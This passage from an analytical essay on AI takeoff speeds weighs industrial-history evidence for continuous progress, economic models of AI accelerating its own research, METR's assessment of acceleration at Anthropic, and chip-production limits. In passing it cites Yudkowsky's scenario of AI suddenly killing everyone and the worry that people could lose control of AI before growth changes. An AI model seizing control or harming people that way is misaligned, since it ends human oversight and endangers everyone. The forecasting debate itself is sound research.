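The size of the price drop also depends on which tasks are measured. On Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding, Astra ties with Fable 5.1 at about 60% of the cost per task, not 43%. Fable 5.1 had been on sale for only two days when Astra came out, so the 57% drop reflects a rival with different costs and margins entering the market, rather than a fall of that size in anyone's production costs. A glut similarly pushed down the price of storage batteries in 2025.

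## Whether the industrial record is a guide to AI

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or in which it transforms economic growth. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which AI Impacts summarises, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* uses world output instead. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in the world economy, and Bostrom would probably call it moderate.

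A discontinuous takeoff would have no warning period. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long expected a sudden takeoff, told Paul Christiano in a 2021 debate that economic growth might stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. Christiano thinks they disagree mostly about what happens before very powerful AI exists, because he expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then.

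Continuous progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which no single step is large. In this model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year.

### A growing sector inside a slower economy

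In the thread under Garfinkel's post, Christiano gave an example of how a continuous process can make total growth look abrupt. If the automated part of the economy grows by about 50% a year, it adds 5 percentage points to total growth when it reaches 10% of the economy, and 10 points about two years later. In the table, the automated sector starts at 1% of output and everything else grows by 3% a year.

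| Year | Automated share of output | Points it adds to growth | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 2 | 5% |
| 6 | 9% | 4 | 7% |
| 8 | 17% | 8 | 11% |
| 10 | 30% | 15 | 17% |
| 12 | 48% | 24 | 26% |
| 14 | 66% | 33 | 34% |

The economy's growth rate rises from 5% to 26% in eight years, although each sector grows at a constant rate. Around year 13, output doubles within four years for the first time. It never doubles within one year, because neither sector grows faster than 50% a year.

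*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that a growing AI sector may hardly affect total output until it is close to transforming the economy. Whether such a takeoff counts as slow depends on how fast the sector grows. If it triples every year, the first four-year doubling of world output ends only about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If it grows more than about 3.2-fold a year, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling ends, and the takeoff counts as fast even though the sector's growth rate has stayed constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Revenue growth from a small base is a poor guide to how fast a sector could grow once it makes up 10% of the world economy, but it shows that growth near the threshold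 isn't absurd.

The example also assumes that automated goods keep their value as they become abundant. Suppose half of a $100 basket of goods becomes ten times cheaper and the other half stays the same. The basket then costs $55. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket still costs just over $50. Measured output would be nearly the same in both cases, for the same reason that Ford's moving assembly line barely changed the price of a car. Christiano accepts that this dependence between sectors makes the effect less clear, and he thinks realistic numbers are unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his definition. Other researchers conclude that output is the wrong thing to watch, since people could lose control of AI before growth changes much.

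### Why effort should make progress smoother

The main argument for continuity is that where many people are already working to improve something, they have found most of the easy gains, and further progress comes in small steps. Suppose an idea would eventually make training an AI model ten times cheaper. In a field of ten researchers, it might go unnoticed for years and then arrive nearly complete. In a field of ten thousand, somebody will probably try a crude version that saves 20%, and competitors will copy and improve it until they reach the full tenfold gain.

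Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in response to Sempere's list of 50 technologies. He thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big discontinuity at some point in its history. His estimate for AI was much lower, partly because the jump would have to come around the time AI reaches human level. At Sempere's estimate of about 1% a year, the chance of a jump within a given five-year window is only about 5%. Shah added that a great deal of effort already goes into AI, that nobody can point to a coming breakthrough that would cause a jump, and that the jump would have to be enormous. These reasons put his estimate well below 5%, before he allowed for the chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong.

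Shah also sorted the historical cases by how much effort people had put into improving the thing being measured. Petroleum use can jump when petroleum replaces a worse fuel, but nobody had been trying to maximise petroleum use, so the jump is little evidence about progress in heating homes or travelling. He accepted printing as a probable jump and thought neglect partly explained it. Europe was spending about 25,000 person-years of labour a year to produce roughly 50,000 manuscripts, and presumably put far less effort into finding a better method.

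AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It starts from a very low base rate of large jumps and finds no convincing reason to think one is more likely with AGI, though it considers the question open. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps when it wrote this. Its later search found more, but mainly examined promising candidates.

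The industrial cases support the argument only as a tendency. Cargo handling was an old industry with a lot of money at stake, yet docks that converted to containers raised output per worker-hour 18-fold. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but more than ten years passed before Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it into an injectable drug. Valuable improvements can go unused for a long time if they require many firms to change together, or if the people who know about them misjudge their use. AI companies seem less prone to the first problem, since one company can train a new kind of model without waiting for other firms to change.

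### Smooth costs and sudden replacement

Yudkowsky objects that a smooth metric can hide jumps in what matters. This could happen when AI replaces workers. Suppose employers pay between $36 and $44 for a unit of work, depending on the worker, and an AI system that can do the same work costs more than $44, but its cost falls by a steady percentage each year. No employer can save money by switching until the cost falls below $44, and every employer can once it falls below $36.

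| Yearly fall in the AI's cost | Time to fall from $44 to $36 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 6.6 years |
| 13%, as for lithium-ion cells | 17 months |
| 50% | 3.5 months |
| 97%, as for the price of GPT-4-level output | 3 weeks |

At the fastest rate of cost decline, an entire occupation would go from safe to replaceable in less than a month, even though the AI's cost followed a straight line on a log scale. The speed depends on how quickly the AI's cost falls and how similar the workers' costs are. Anyone looking only at employment would probably think the technology had suddenly improved.

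The example covers only the time until employers have a reason to switch, and switching itself takes longer. California's tomato growers took about five years to extend the switch from a few per cent of the crop to nearly all of it, even under pressure from a shortage of workers. AI also tends to take over some of a person's tasks before it can do the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

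Someone who believes in continuity can reply that thresholds like this are predictable. If we know the wage and the trend in AI's cost, we can estimate when AI will become cheaper than the worker, just as somebody following both ships and aircraft could have foreseen the jump in transatlantic speed. This works for costs, but prediction is harder when nobody knows where the threshold is, such as how reliable a system must be before a hospital will let it work unsupervised. Shah agrees that particular abilities can appear abruptly, and gives arithmetic in language models as an example, but he doubts that we can infer much from this about broader measures of what AI can do.

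### Nuclear weapons, apes and other breaks

Yudkowsky also argues that history contains real breaks, and nuclear weapons are the hardest to dismiss. One critic of trend-based forecasting extended this argument in a discussion of AI Impacts' research. He argued that a scientist in the 1930s would have learned nothing useful from a chart of conventional explosives, but could already have used measurements of atomic masses to work out how much energy a nucleus could release. He concluded that we should study the physical limits of computation and ignore analogies with the Wright brothers or Moore's law.

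This is good advice when the relevant theory exists. Physicists could calculate the energy from splitting an atom before anyone built a bomb, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained. Shah replies that people who knew the physics seem to have been able to see the big jumps in physical technology coming, though he admits that this may be hindsight. He sees nothing similar ahead in AI. He understands Yudkowsky to believe that general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks now do, so discovering it would be like discovering new physics. Shah doesn't believe this, and much of their disagreement depends on it.

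The usual evidence for such a break is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, and their brains differ mainly in size, yet only humans build cities. A modest increase in an AI system's size might then bring a similarly large gain in ability. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build cities or do physics. Had it been, ape-sized brains might have been only somewhat worse at those things than ours. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. On this point the comparison with industry favours continuity, because AI developers deliberately train for the abilities they want to sell.

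Software is also unusual in that a company can copy a finished system onto thousands of computers at almost no cost. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player, which also spreads easily but only replaces a slightly worse one. Copying can amplify a jump in quality, but it can't create one if the previous version was nearly as good and equally widespread.

AI Impacts treats uneven skills in much the same way. By the time a self-driving car is good enough at its weakest skill to replace a driver, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might jump when such cars arrive. But people rarely have to hand over a whole job at once, and a car that warns its driver about bicycles can deliver some of the gain years earlier.

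### Whether a few large S-curves explain most growth

The first commenter on Garfinkel's post could accept all of these replies and still expect a few large S-curves to dominate, both within industries and in the world economy. DNA sequencing fits this picture, since four of the nearly 21 years in NHGRI's record account for more than half of the fall in cost on a log scale. Most other cases don't fit, and large jumps made up only a small part of the progress even in the trends that AI Impacts studied.

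The commenter thought he could name specific causes for each shift in the world economy. Christiano warned him that too many such causes would make the process continuous again. He saw only the start of farming as a clear candidate for a discontinuity in growth, because it has the same structure as the automated sector. Total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow. If found food stays constant while farmed food increases, total food grows faster once farming supplies a large share of it.

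Christiano also objected that a history made of three separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a single smooth curve, including the growth rate of each stage and the dates of the changes. It can therefore fit the data better without being more likely to be true, because each particular set of numbers has a low prior probability. The commenter accepted this and said he was much more confident that some S-curve-like shifts had mattered than that any three specific ones had.

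### Choosing the metric afterwards

Some critics think the exercise is empty because, after any event, somebody can find a measure that moved smoothly. Explosive power per dollar may have done so for nuclear weapons. One critic joked that if humanity survived a takeoff that lasted a weekend, a future blogger would plot the improvements and announce that there had been no discontinuity. Even a takeoff that fast would consist of many small improvements when measured hour by hour.

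Choosing a curve after seeing the data can hide a jump. AI Impacts found no large jump in telecommunications, but it had fitted a curve whose growth rate itself rises exponentially, and Shah conceded that he would never have chosen that formula in advance. People looking for jumps can likewise pick a feature that nobody cared about before, such as the altitude of an artillery shell.

Forecasters can avoid most of this by naming the measure and the trend before the event. Farmer and Lafond's tests simulated this with past data, and Epoch's trend line for AI capability came close to GPT-6 Astra's score. A forecast like that could have failed, so its success is some evidence for continuity over short periods. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research.

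### When a technology speeds up its own research

The industrial record might mislead us mainly because an AI system good enough at research could take over most of the work of improving AI. Some industrial technologies, such as computer chips, help engineers design better versions of themselves, while others, such as tomato harvesters, do not. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate, but said it would change its mind if quantitative models suggested otherwise.

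Cunningham and colleagues provide such a model. They start from a standard description of research. If $A$ is the efficiency of a technology and $L$ the number of researchers, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as the technology improves if $\beta$ is positive and speeds up if $\beta$ is negative. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, $\beta$ is clearly positive. Those industries kept up steady growth only by adding researchers.

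In AI, $A$ is the efficiency of the training methods, and more capable models add to the research effort. The loop can sustain an acceleration without any growth in outside inputs if

$$r \times s \times c > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The factor $c$ is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch index when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7, and they put it at 6.5. The remaining factor, $s$, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra index point. Given these values of $r$ and $c$, $s$ has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

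Cunningham and colleagues use the speed-ups that AI engineers report to estimate that $s$ has been around 9% since coding agents came into use. That makes the product about 0.6, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it is rising.

A loop below the threshold can still greatly amplify outside improvements. If an outside improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, the total is $1/(1-0.6)$, or 2.5%. By the same formula, a loop of 0.5 doubles the effect of outside improvements and a loop of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. So as the loop strengthens from zero towards one, we should expect changes of slope well before any explosive growth.

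The estimate is very rough. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list one estimate that training methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the other values stayed the same, the threshold for $s$ would drop to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. On the other hand, OpenAI says the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, $r$ is lower and the threshold is higher.

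Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times more efficient lowers total computation to 55% of its original level, but another tenfold gain lowers it only to 50.5%. AI progress would then follow a fast S-curve, surging and then stalling until somebody improved the first process.

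*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result by assuming much more automation. In its simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Growth can't literally become infinite, but the simulation shows how strongly the outcome depends on whether AI can do all of the research or only most of it.

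### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most about how AI affects its own research. In a public document in August 2026, it said that AI was speeding up this research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the document. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi) reports that Anthropic's September estimate, for the release of Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

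Also in September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure had been below 1% in February. It measures adoption, so its rapid rise doesn't mean that research is speeding up at the same rate. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal records and staff. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth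 in training computation wasn't the cause.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. METR's overall range for the speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's index, like Epoch's, may exaggerate progress on work that is hard to check, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

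A rate 1.9 times as high is a change of slope, and falls short of the factor of three in the working test. We would expect about this much from a feedback loop with a strength of 0.5, which can't sustain itself at that level. But a loop that was growing strong enough to sustain itself would also double the rate first, so we can't tell from this one result which we are seeing. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative.

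Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take

$$\frac{0.5}{12} + 0.5 \approx 0.54$$

of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8. The two figures are therefore compatible if much of the work still proceeds at its old pace. The employees may also simply be overestimating. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its May 2026 review of the company's risk report, partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

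Several leaders of AI companies describe the feedback as stronger or closer than Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and called for the industry to slow down. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* that many tasks in AI research take a person a few hours, and the best models can now often complete tasks of that length. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

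These people know things that outsiders don't, but they also have products to sell. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, was more cautious in his response to METR, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that AI is speeding up research but that it is hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

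In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early sign of a possible discontinuity. They suggest that governments rethink any assumption of slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% figure measures something slightly different, but it rose from almost nothing to about half that threshold in well under a year.

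### Chip factories as a limit

AI research needs computers as well as ideas, and the physical production of chips may not speed up much. An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory estimated that if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed, the capacity to make advanced chips would grow by 17% to 18% a year instead of 14%. It would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. Even capable humanoid robots would hardly change this, because machines already do most of the work in a modern chip factory.

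His reasons are mostly delays. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps. Engineers can't fully simulate how those steps interact, so they have to make real wafers and look for defects. AI could analyse the defects in minutes but would still have to wait for the next batch. The engineer is moderately confident about these obstacles but calls his growth figure a guess.

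The computing power available for AI has grown much faster than factory capacity because chips have improved and AI has taken a growing share of what the factories make. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3.3-fold growth a year for AI chips. AI's share of production can't exceed 100%, so growth in AI computing should eventually slow towards the growth of factory capacity plus whatever better designs add.

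Chip factories limit a takeoff that depends on more hardware, but better training methods can raise capability on existing chips. Testing those methods also takes computing power. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A chip shortage will slow AI systems that do research if they need experiments as much as people do, but it will matter much less if they can work with fewer or smaller ones. Attempts to estimate how far extra labour can replace experiments in AI research have so far been inconclusive.
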